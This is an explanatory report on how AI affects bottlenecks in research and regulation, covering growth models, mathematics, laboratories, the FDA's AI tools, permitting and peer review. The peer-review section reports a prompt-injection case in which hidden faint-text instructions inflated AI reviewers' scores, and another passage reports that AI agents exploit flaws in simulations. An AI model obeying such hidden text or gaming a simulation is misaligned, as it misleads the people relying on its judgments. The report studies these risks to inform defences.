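Forecasts for the next decade depend on more ordinary assumptions. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), economists disagree mainly about how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms will adopt it, and how much firms must invest in other things to benefit from it. Different assumptions lead to very different estimates. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

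### Adding a step whose speed the law fixes

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the weak links are tasks that people do slowly. The model has no regulators, courts or funding agencies, and waiting for a permit isn't a task that a better machine could take over. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), which reviews and extends growth models, lists the effect of institutional lags and limits as an open question.

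The formulas for the whole economy also measure a step's importance by its share of cost, which can be very misleading about delay. Suppose a permit accounts for 1% of a project's cost and half of its time. With σ at 0.5, the cost formula implies that infinite productivity in everything except the permit would raise output a hundredfold, yet each project would still take half as long as before. The formula also implies that an instant, free permit would raise output by 1%, although it would halve the wait for the result.

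A legal rule can be put into such a model in at least three ways, with quite different effects. The simplest is to model a law that reserves a task for people, such as signing off on a diagnosis. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model with some physical tasks that no amount of computing power can automate. A task reserved by law would work the same way, except that a legislature could lift the restriction in a day.

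A delay and a capacity limit need a separate equation. If inventors have I(t) inventions ready for approval in year t, approval takes d years, and the regulator can decide at most C cases a year, then

approvals in year t = the smaller of I(t − d) and C,

as long as no queue has built up from earlier years. The wait d only postpones the benefit of extra inventions, but approvals can't rise above C however many inventions AI produces, whatever the value of σ in the laboratories.

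A delay slows growth more if it is part of the loop that drives explosive growth. If inventors must wait two years for approval before they can use each new generation of technology to develop the next, the doublings that need 20, ten and five years of research will take 22, 12 and seven years, and none can ever take less than two. Growth then approaches 41% a year, about 20 times today's rate, instead of becoming infinite. With a five-year wait, the limit would be about 15%. Legal delays can therefore prevent infinite growth and still allow growth far faster than any in history.

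This limit applies only if each round of improvement needs a regulator's approval. New drugs and power stations need approval, but an AI company can generally use a better training method as soon as it finds one. So AI could improve at an accelerating rate while the number of new drugs grew no faster than the capacity to test and review them.

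## What has AI done to the bottlenecks in research so far?

In theory, AI should speed up a field most when it can do nearly every step of the work. Events in 2026 largely support this. Mathematics moved faster than ever, while many laboratory scientists say untested ideas are piling up. Much of the difference comes from validation, because a computer can check a proof, but someone has to make a new material before anyone can measure it.

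### Proofs that a computer can check

AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in about six months, more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so it doesn't favour the ones AI solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

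The biggest batch of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try, and the model produced 722 papers on 372 open problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved only about 6% of the problems it attempted. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

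A 6% success rate is not a problem when failed attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $500, the 4,000 attempts cost $2 million, or about $8,500 per full solution. If testing each attempt also took $100,000 of laboratory work, each full solution would cost about $1.7 million, as much as a typical R01 grant.

For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this is much less work than reading the proof. One paper, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

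Checking an AI's result can be very quick. On a Sunday afternoon in July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

DeBardeleben gives the example of a public table that records the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of two limits, one on how many links each point may have and one on how many steps apart any two points may be. By 7 October 2026, researchers had broken records 192 times that year, in 80 of the 126 categories. The surge came just as AI-assisted search methods arrived, though this doesn't prove that AI caused it.

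Public lists of problems also helped to direct the work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Anyone with an AI system could then see what to try and what would count as success.

In mathematics, finding a proof is no longer always the slowest step. DeBardeleben expects formal checking, review and correction to become the bottleneck. AI is already helping with formal checking by translating ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*).

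Mathematicians need no laboratory, volunteers or permits. Their success therefore can't show whether physical or institutional limits matter more in other fields.

### AI research still needs experiments

AI research is a better test because companies can do most of it without outside approval but need scarce computer chips to try out their ideas. If institutions were the only thing slowing research, AI research should have sped up almost as much as mathematics.

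AI does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter had also reached a record, though more chips may explain some of the increase.

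Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was more positive. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

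An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but both statements may be right. If ideas get harder to find, as they have in chipmaking, progress might have slowed without AI. In that case, AI's contribution would have helped keep the index steady. AI may also have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements.

Researchers still have to test a new training method by training a model with it, which takes time on expensive chips. AI research is therefore between mathematics and biology in how easily results can be checked. A computer can do the checking, but each check can cost far more than checking a proof.

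### More ideas than laboratories can test

The best evidence on other sciences is still the survey by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In it, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages, and 41% reported a growing backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines the survey with data on 15 million interactions with Google's AI and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models.

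Fifteen of the 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer. Google sells AI to scientists, so it benefits from a finding that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. The growing backlog is a less flattering result, but it also supports the case for automated laboratories, in which Google DeepMind is investing. Apart from the doubts about online panels, the results are uncertain because participants had to judge from memory how their work had changed over two years.

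Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who said AI saved them time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spent more than a quarter.

The bottleneck is sometimes outside the laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly a quarter of participants said physical experiments or data collection now limited them. The share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. So the "later stages" must also include other work, such as checking and analysis.

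A larger backlog can be useful. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year. If AI lengthens its list from 20 to 200, the laboratory may be able to choose a better ten. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, so it can't show whether this is happening.

A few cases are encouraging. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two, and the company's AI system, Co-Scientist, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the system's did. Five drugs are too few to show that AI chooses better than experts, and a company will naturally publicise its successes.

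In another case, Co-Scientist took two days to suggest how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out the same explanation. The suggestion might have saved them years, but they spent some of that decade running the experiments that proved it, which Co-Scientist didn't do.

Data from Anthropic show that scientists use AI mainly for work on a computer. The company's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with its AI, Claude, and surveyed 528 researchers. Those surveyed called generating ideas and collecting data the most important tasks, but scientists mostly used Claude for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for physical tasks. These details come from a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific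 Discovery* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the most use where AI already performs well.

The Anthropic study also estimates that AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science with its current abilities, and raise it by up to 15 or 16 times if it did every non-physical step. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and both fields need little laboratory work.

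*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. All three authors work for OpenAI.

Direct measurements from laboratories would be better evidence, but the best-known example, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in a materials laboratory, can't be relied on. MIT had no confidence in the paper's data and disowned it. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) includes the university's statement.

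### How much faster could biomedical research go?

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They collected published reports of how much AI had sped up these tasks. They concluded that AI could already make research about twice as fast, and that future systems working with little supervision could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster.

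The reported gains vary enormously:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article | 10 to 40 hours | 8 minutes | 75 to 300 times |
| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 10 to 12 hours | 5 minutes | 120 to 140 times |
| Analysing one set of cell measurements | 10 to 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 to 4 times |
| Making 20 related compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
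| Engineering a protein | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 1 to 2 times |

The largest gains are for single tasks that suit the software, and some depend on people's estimates of how long the work normally takes. The protein project is more informative because it covers a longer piece of research. It took six months, including shipping delays. The scientists who ran it thought better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks. If they are right, the same technology could make the work hardly any faster or up to 50 times faster, depending on how people organise it.

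Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI could make designing and running experiments much faster. They thought large gains were more plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight named the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as a critical bottleneck.

The sample was only eight people, who gave their views before the advances of 2026. Their doubts about AI designing experiments may already be out of date, since design is largely reasoning, but their doubts about it running experiments are harder to dismiss.

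### Which limits are physical?

Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval as a cognitive task, since it consists of paperwork and deliberation. But filling in the forms in a minute doesn't make a committee meet sooner. Consider an invented project that takes 100 weeks:

| Part of the project (weeks) | Today | With the largest speed-ups | With faster approval too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning, analysis and writing | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
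| Hands-on laboratory work | 30 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Waiting for cells to grow | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Waiting for ethics approval | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 21.7 | 14.7 |

The speed-ups alone make the project 4.6 times as fast. The wait for approval then takes up 37% of the project's time, up from 8%. Cutting that wait to a week would make the project 6.8 times as fast as it was originally, but eliminating it would raise that only to 7.3, because the cells still need 12 weeks. Faster research can therefore make a minor institutional delay important without making it the main obstacle.

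It is often hard to classify a limit on research as physical or institutional. Hours of darkness limit how long a telescope can observe, but funders decide how many telescopes to build. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and recommends that governments pay for more. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories.

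Money can't remove every physical limit. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories have so far been limited mostly to certain chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI could also make it harder to find enough patients for clinical trials. If AI designs treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

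Simulation can replace some experiments but not all. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, recommend using it to weed out poor ideas before they reach the laboratory. They warn that AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulation, so a design that scores well there may fail in reality.

Still, physical steps can become far cheaper, so today's laboratory methods need not be a permanent limit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of reading a complete human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. AI might help produce more such improvements, for example by finding measurements that show sooner whether an experiment is working.

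### More papers, and less to learn from good prose

Writing has no such physical limits, so AI affected it quickly. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They trained software to recognise AI-assisted writing, then compared scientists who seemed to have started using AI with similar scientists who hadn't.

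Scientists who appeared to use AI posted about a third more papers on a site for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on two other sites, one for biology and one for social science. The gains were largest among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, who may previously have lost a lot of time writing in English. For them, AI may be removing an obstacle unrelated to the quality of their research.

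The increase may be partly due to timing. The software can detect that a scientist has started using AI only when the scientist posts a paper, and scientists tend to post papers in productive periods. But the increase also fits the most obvious explanation, that writing had been slowing scientists down.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that among papers people seemed to have written unaided, those with more complex writing were more likely to get into a journal, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Editors and reviewers therefore can't rely on polished prose as a quick sign of good research, at a time when they have more papers to judge. If the number of papers rises by a third and reviewers' total time stays the same, they have a quarter less time for each paper on average.

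In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million natural science papers to study AI's effect on careers and topics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics was nearly 5% narrower, and researchers engaged with each other's work 22% less, according to Requarth (2026) in *AI won't fix a broken system*.

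These figures don't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious scientists in well-funded groups may be more likely to use AI and would have published more anyway. The study also covers decades of machine learning, so it provides little evidence about chatbots in particular.

A plausible cause of the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data. About half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas in their field. A 5% narrowing is small, and would be worth accepting if AI really did triple the amount of useful research. The danger is greater if the neglected topics include some that would have opened up a new field.

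### More applications for the same money

AI also makes grant applications easier to write. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which pays for postdoctoral research, received 17,058 fellowship applications in 2025, 65% more than the year before. If the number of awards stays the same, an increase of that size cuts each applicant's chances by about 40%. AI is only one possible cause, because cuts to American science in 2025 also gave researchers a reason to look for work in Europe.

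Submissions to conferences have grown similarly. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received 12,343 papers in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. Some of this increase comes from the growth of the field rather than faster writing.

NIH found that some people were submitting large numbers of applications that AI might have written, including one investigator who submitted more than 40 in a single round. It therefore limited each principal investigator to six applications a year from September 2025, and said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed.

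The limit stops the most extreme cases but does little about a general increase in applications. If every investigator went from two applications a year to four, the total would double and nobody would reach the limit. The rule against AI-written applications covers this case in principle, but to enforce it NIH would have to distinguish proposals that AI developed from those it only edited.

More applications needn't slow science if each takes much less time to write. But a scientist who saves a week on one proposal may spend it on another, because everyone is competing for the same money. Applicants as a group would then save no time, and review panels would have more proposals to read. Funders could use AI to help read them.

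### Could more output slow science?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science as a whole even if it helps individual scientists. They note that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 without a matching rise in progress. They conclude that producing papers wasn't the bottleneck, so producing them faster wouldn't relieve it.

In their view, progress depends more on readers' limited attention and on the field's willingness to give up a bad theory. AI may help a bad theory survive by making its predictions more accurate. An astronomer who thought the Sun went round the Earth could have trained a neural network on past observations and predicted the planets' positions very well, and would then have had less reason to question the theory.

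Errors are another concern, because many scientists who use AI have little training in software and reviewers rarely check their code. A common mistake is data leakage, in which information about the correct answers gets into the data used to train a model, making the model look more accurate than it is. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) warns that systems designed to do research on their own also make this mistake, and that people who read only the finished paper can easily miss it.

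Scientists' own optimism is weak evidence that AI will speed up discovery. In the study by Liao and colleagues, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. But if those tasks aren't what limits the field, scientists could all save time without making more discoveries.

The results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against the argument. AI produced a large number of papers, and some of them solved problems that mathematicians had cared about for decades, so the results can't be explained as just an increase in the number of papers.

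Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that solving problems isn't the same as understanding them. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's October release, but he expects applications once mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

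AI can already build on its own work before most mathematicians have absorbed it. One paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether a single method can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release. An error in one paper could therefore spread to others.

AI can also increase the attention available to science, because it can read papers as well as write them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI-assisted search led people to newer and more varied work. This is evidence against the fear that as the number of papers grows, readers will return to the same famous ones.

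But mathematics is unusually well protected from the problems Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how persuasive the prose is, and a computer can reject an invalid one at almost no expense. In nutrition or psychology, refuting a plausible but false result may require an expensive new study, which earns researchers little credit. Their argument is much stronger in such fields, where AI has made claims easier to produce but not much easier to check.

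## Can AI make regulators, funders and journals faster?

The institutions that receive these extra papers and applications can use AI too. How much time it saves them depends on which part of their work is slow.

| Part of the work | What AI can do | What needs a change of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | Summarise files, write first drafts, spot missing documents | Permission to use the tools |
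| Judging evidence | Find errors, compare a case with earlier ones | How much proof an applicant must supply |
| Waiting periods set by law | Nothing | The length of the period |
| Consultation | Sort and summarise comments | Who may comment or object, and for how long |
| Taking responsibility | Record the reasons for a decision | Who must sign, and who answers for mistakes |

If the law gives the public 45 days to comment on a plan, the period lasts 45 days even if software reads every comment in a minute.

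### AI inside the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant that helps its staff write and summarise reports. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), some staff said Elsa was accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers. The FDA said that by December more than 70% of staff were using it voluntarily. The agency then added AI agents for more complex tasks, including parts of drug review. In spring 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 sources of application data into one system. It began connecting Elsa to that system so that staff would no longer have to upload documents by hand.

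There is much less information on how much time this saves. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that an FDA official credited AI with making the agency about 85% more efficient at handling requests for government records. This is useful, but it doesn't get drugs to patients sooner. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up approvals, but that figure doesn't show how much time they saved. FDA officials also say that AI makes no regulatory decisions and that staff verify its work at every stage.

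The programme has since lost its main supporters. Commissioner Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left the FDA by July 2026, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

### Did AI keep drug reviews on time in 2025?

The FDA lost many reviewers in 2025, but most new drugs still got their decisions on schedule. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* reports that between the ends of June and September, staffing fell by 13% at the centre that reviews most drugs and by 14% at the one that reviews vaccines and gene therapies. The FDA says it lost a fifth of its review staff over the year (Gingery 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

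Zachary Brennan of Endpoints News analysed all 53 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises his analysis, which was published on 8 January 2026. Most reviews took the usual six to ten months. Only two took more than a year, and in both cases the FDA had extended the review to consider new data.

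These results don't show that AI was the reason, and the timing makes that unlikely. A drug that the FDA approved in August 2025 after a ten-month review entered review in October 2024, eight months before Elsa's launch. Many of the recorded departures also came too late in the year to affect most of these reviews.

A simpler explanation is that the FDA prioritized work with deadlines at the expense of other work. In *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (BioCentury, 2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials said the agency had become slower to advise on early and mid-stage drugs, and that its advice had got worse. Approval times can't reflect this damage yet, because those drugs are years from approval.

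The analysis also covers only drugs the FDA approved in 2025, so it misses any application still waiting at the end of the year. Broader counts look worse. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets found that 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025, including new uses for existing drugs, came on time, compared with the usual 85% to 90%. PharmaVoice also quotes RBC as saying that missed deadlines rose from about 4% to 11%, though the two sets of figures seem to count different things.

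The FDA is recruiting more than 1,000 people, partly to speed up reviews, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*, so it evidently doesn't expect AI to replace the reviewers it lost. To measure how much AI helps, the FDA could give the next version of Elsa to randomly chosen review teams first, then compare their speed and mistakes with those of the other teams.

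### Changing the trials instead

Regulatory review takes up less than a tenth of a drug's development time, so changes to trials could save far more time than faster review. In April 2026 the FDA announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen would each send it safety signals and results from a cancer trial while the trial was under way. Normally a company submits data after collecting and analysing them, and development pauses between phases. The FDA hopes to shorten or remove that pause.

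Software makes the reporting possible, but the pause will shrink only if the FDA agrees in advance which results will let a company continue. Patients will take just as long to respond to the drug. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* notes that a stream of data can't replace meetings between companies and the agency. Companies and academics have also asked the FDA to set clear goals and measures for a related pilot of AI in early trials, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

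A bigger reform did not require AI. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that for most drugs they would normally require one pivotal trial, the kind meant to prove that a drug works, instead of two. This could save companies a lot of money, but it also weakens the evidence. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in any one trial, one useless drug in 40 would pass a single trial, but only one in 1,600 would pass two. The FDA can also consider other evidence, which lowers the risk. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

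### Environmental permits

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they approve them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government laboratory, has built a set of AI tools called PermitAI to help. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* gives the results of its own tests:

| Task | Time saved | Basis |
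|---|---|---|
| Searching past reviews | About 50% | Feedback from test users, of whom there were over 700 |
| Sorting public comments | 94% on average | More than ten real cases from four agencies |
| Drafting sections of a review | Up to about 15% | Judgements by 19 experts |

The saving is smallest for drafting, which requires the most understanding of the project. The drafting figure comes from a test by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues that used 102 tasks based on documents from 18 agencies. OpenAI (2026), which helped run the test, says the AI was given the relevant documents in advance and might not detect outdated or conflicting ones. The test used GPT-5, so current models may do better.

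OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks. Faster drafting alone can't achieve that. If a review takes 24 months and drafting takes eight of them, cutting drafting time by 15% saves about five weeks. Even instant drafting would leave 16 months of surveys, consultation and decisions.

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, objects that old reviews contain weak analysis, which AI could copy into new ones. It also fears that officials will treat comments as data to process, which is a reasonable worry, particularly when software sorts the comments. If 500 people complain about noise and one fisherman explains where the salmon spawn, officials need to read the fisherman's comment more than they need a good summary of the other 500. Software that generally sorts comments as experts do in tests could still lose a rare one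 like his.

### Reactor licences and ethics approval

In a test announced in 2026, software from the company Everstar turned an existing safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of a licence application. The work took one day, while a team usually takes four to six weeks, according to the US Department of Energy. ExecutiveGov reports that the software also listed information missing from the application.

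The one day doesn't include producing the safety analysis or having engineers check the result. The applicant saves time, but the regulator still has to review the document. Microsoft's tool for similar documents also drafts reports and leaves the safety judgements to people, according to Quartz.

AI may help more when a design changes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes how the industry keeps safety information in separate, static documents. If software linked those documents to the design, engineers could find every passage affected by a new pump without rereading thousands of pages.

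The US has also set a maximum of 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). If licences now come faster, it will be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the deadline.

Ethics approval depends even more on people. Hebenstreit and colleagues call it the most human-centred step in biomedical research today, though AI is starting to help prepare documents, check compliance and screen proposals for ethical problems. These uses don't show that approval has become faster. Writing an application faster doesn't make a committee meet sooner. But if a committee meets once a month and would have sent an application back for a missing consent form, software that catches the omission before submission saves a month.

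### AI as a referee

Experiments with AI reviewers have mostly used models much weaker than today's. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. For papers from the *Nature* family of journals, GPT-4's points overlapped with a human reviewer's by about 31%, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. Because human reviewers agree so little, a model can match that rate without being a good judge of research.

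A better test is whether AI can find a known error. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers, each containing a deliberate error, and GPT-4 found the error in seven. An AI reviewer of that quality would be useful alongside a human reviewer, but it would be dangerous to use it instead of one.

The organisers of ICLR, a large AI conference, tried a more cautious approach in 2025. An AI system read reviewers' drafts and suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. People still judged the papers, so the system may improve reviews but probably doesn't save reviewers time.

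AI reviewers can also be biased and easy to fool. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues found that AI reviewers favoured well-known authors when they could see the names. Instructions hidden in text too faint for a person to notice raised a paper's average score from about 5.3 to 8 out of ten. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found similar hidden instructions in 17 real preprints.

A journal can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it is harder to stop an author from testing draft after draft on the same AI model and keeping whichever wording scores best. No author could test a thousand drafts on a human referee. A journal that relies on AI for its decisions would therefore need to keep changing its tests, or use AI only to check things that are hard to fake, such as whether the statistics match the data.

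Google DeepMind points out that scientists can use AI to tailor a grant proposal to a funder's criteria and recent winners, so the text reveals less about their own thinking. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Other funders could rely more on track records, but that would favour established scientists. Many funders and journals forbid reviewers to use AI, although Google DeepMind says many reviewers use it secretly. Allowing them to use it openly for narrow tasks, such as finding errors, would be better because funders could then measure how well it works.

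The la Caixa Foundation in Spain has tested software that flags health research proposals with little chance of funding, with people checking the flags. This is a sensible use, because panels are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. But software trained on past decisions may also reject the unusual proposals that past panels disliked.

### Correct isn't the same as important

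A mathematics referee usually has to decide whether a paper is correct, new, and interesting enough to publish. Checking correctness can take months. If a computer has already checked the proof in Lean, the referee can skip most of that work and only has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

A proof checker can confirm endless facts that nobody needs, such as the factors of a random 40-digit number. Whether a theorem matters depends on what else it explains and what mathematicians want to know, and a proof checker has no information about either. Other AI systems can rate a theorem's importance, since they are trained on far more papers than any referee has read. But an editor can't quickly check whether the rating is right, because mathematicians may take years to discover what a result is good for.

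Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses one AI to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another to look for flaws in them. In a February 2026 challenge, it achieved the best result by solving six of ten unpublished research problems. Such systems could help referees check papers that have no Lean proof, though they may miss errors.

### Can AI clear paperwork where politics has failed?

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, argues that AI may be the best chance to cut red tape because politicians lack the will to do it. Reform is often tedious as well as controversial, and AI can do the tedious part. San Francisco and Stanford University used AI to search nearly 16 million words of city law for rules requiring officials to write reports. They found 528 such reports, and the city proposed abolishing 140 of them and changing others.

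Much delay also comes from simple mistakes on forms, and nobody has a reason to oppose fixing them. Honolulu introduced software that catches errors in applications for home building permits, and Cato says the time to complete a permit fell by 70%. That is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Still, it is one of the few reported results that measure an applicant's whole wait.

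These examples support the optimistic argument more where the obstacle is a lack of staff time than where people disagree about the rule. AI can identify which of San Francisco's required reports are obsolete, but officials still have to repeal the requirements, as Cato concedes. Similarly, helping a permit office find the right form won't persuade a resident who opposes a new power line.

### When applicants have AI too

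Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a year and decides 100. AI makes its reviewers twice as fast, but it also makes applications so easy to write that the number triples. The regulator now decides 200 a year and receives 300, so the backlog grows by 100 every year. After five years, 500 applications are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half years.

Doubling reviewers' speed is a demanding assumption. If reading takes up half their time and AI speeds up only the reading, it would have to make reading instant, and reviewers could spend no time checking its output.

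Submissions to some funders and conferences have already grown by more than half in two years or less, but submissions won't necessarily triple everywhere. A drug company still has to run trials before it can apply to the FDA, however quickly it can write the application. The danger is greatest for grant proposals and papers, where writing is a large part of the work. Better software for screening new applications could help too. If it returned 120 of the 300 applications as incomplete or ineligible, the regulator could handle the remaining 180.

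Objections could grow in the same way. Suppose an agency spends 10 days sorting comments on a project and 50 days answering 50 objections. If AI cut the sorting time by 94%, the saving reported for PermitAI, the total would fall from 60 days to just under 51. If opponents then used AI to raise 200 well-researched objections, answering them at the same speed would take 200 days. Some of these objections might reveal real problems, so the extra time wouldn't all be wasted. The agency could also draft its answers with AI, but it would have to defend them in court.

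### Cheaper compliance and more rules

By making paperwork cheaper, AI could also lead governments to demand more of it. A legislator may hesitate to require a report that costs a company $10,000 but see little harm in requiring one that costs $1,000. A company that used to write ten reports for $100,000 might then have to write 150 for $150,000.

More reports wouldn't necessarily be bad if they cost less to write. A rule that prevents $5,000 of harm is wasteful if complying costs $10,000 but worthwhile if it costs $1,000. But a cheap document can still cause a long delay if an official has to approve it, so governments should count that delay as well as the writing cost.

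Surveys of American scientists with federal grants fit this concern. Office software improved between 2005 and 2018, yet the share of research time that scientists spent meeting requirements rose slightly. New rules may have taken up the time that software saved. The surveys can't prove that easier compliance caused the new rules, which often followed scandals or security fears.

### Who answers for a mistake?

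An official who signs a decision has good reason to recheck what AI has done, so the time saved depends much more on how far officials can trust AI's work than on how quickly AI does it. Suppose reading a file takes ten hours, and AI can summarise it in minutes. If the official needs eight hours to check the summary against the file, the work goes only about 1.25 times as fast. If checking takes one hour, it goes nearly ten times as fast.

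Agencies can build trust in AI by measuring its errors. They could give it old files with known problems and compare how many problems it misses with how many human reviewers miss. Officials might then check every claim that affects safety but only a sample of the rest.

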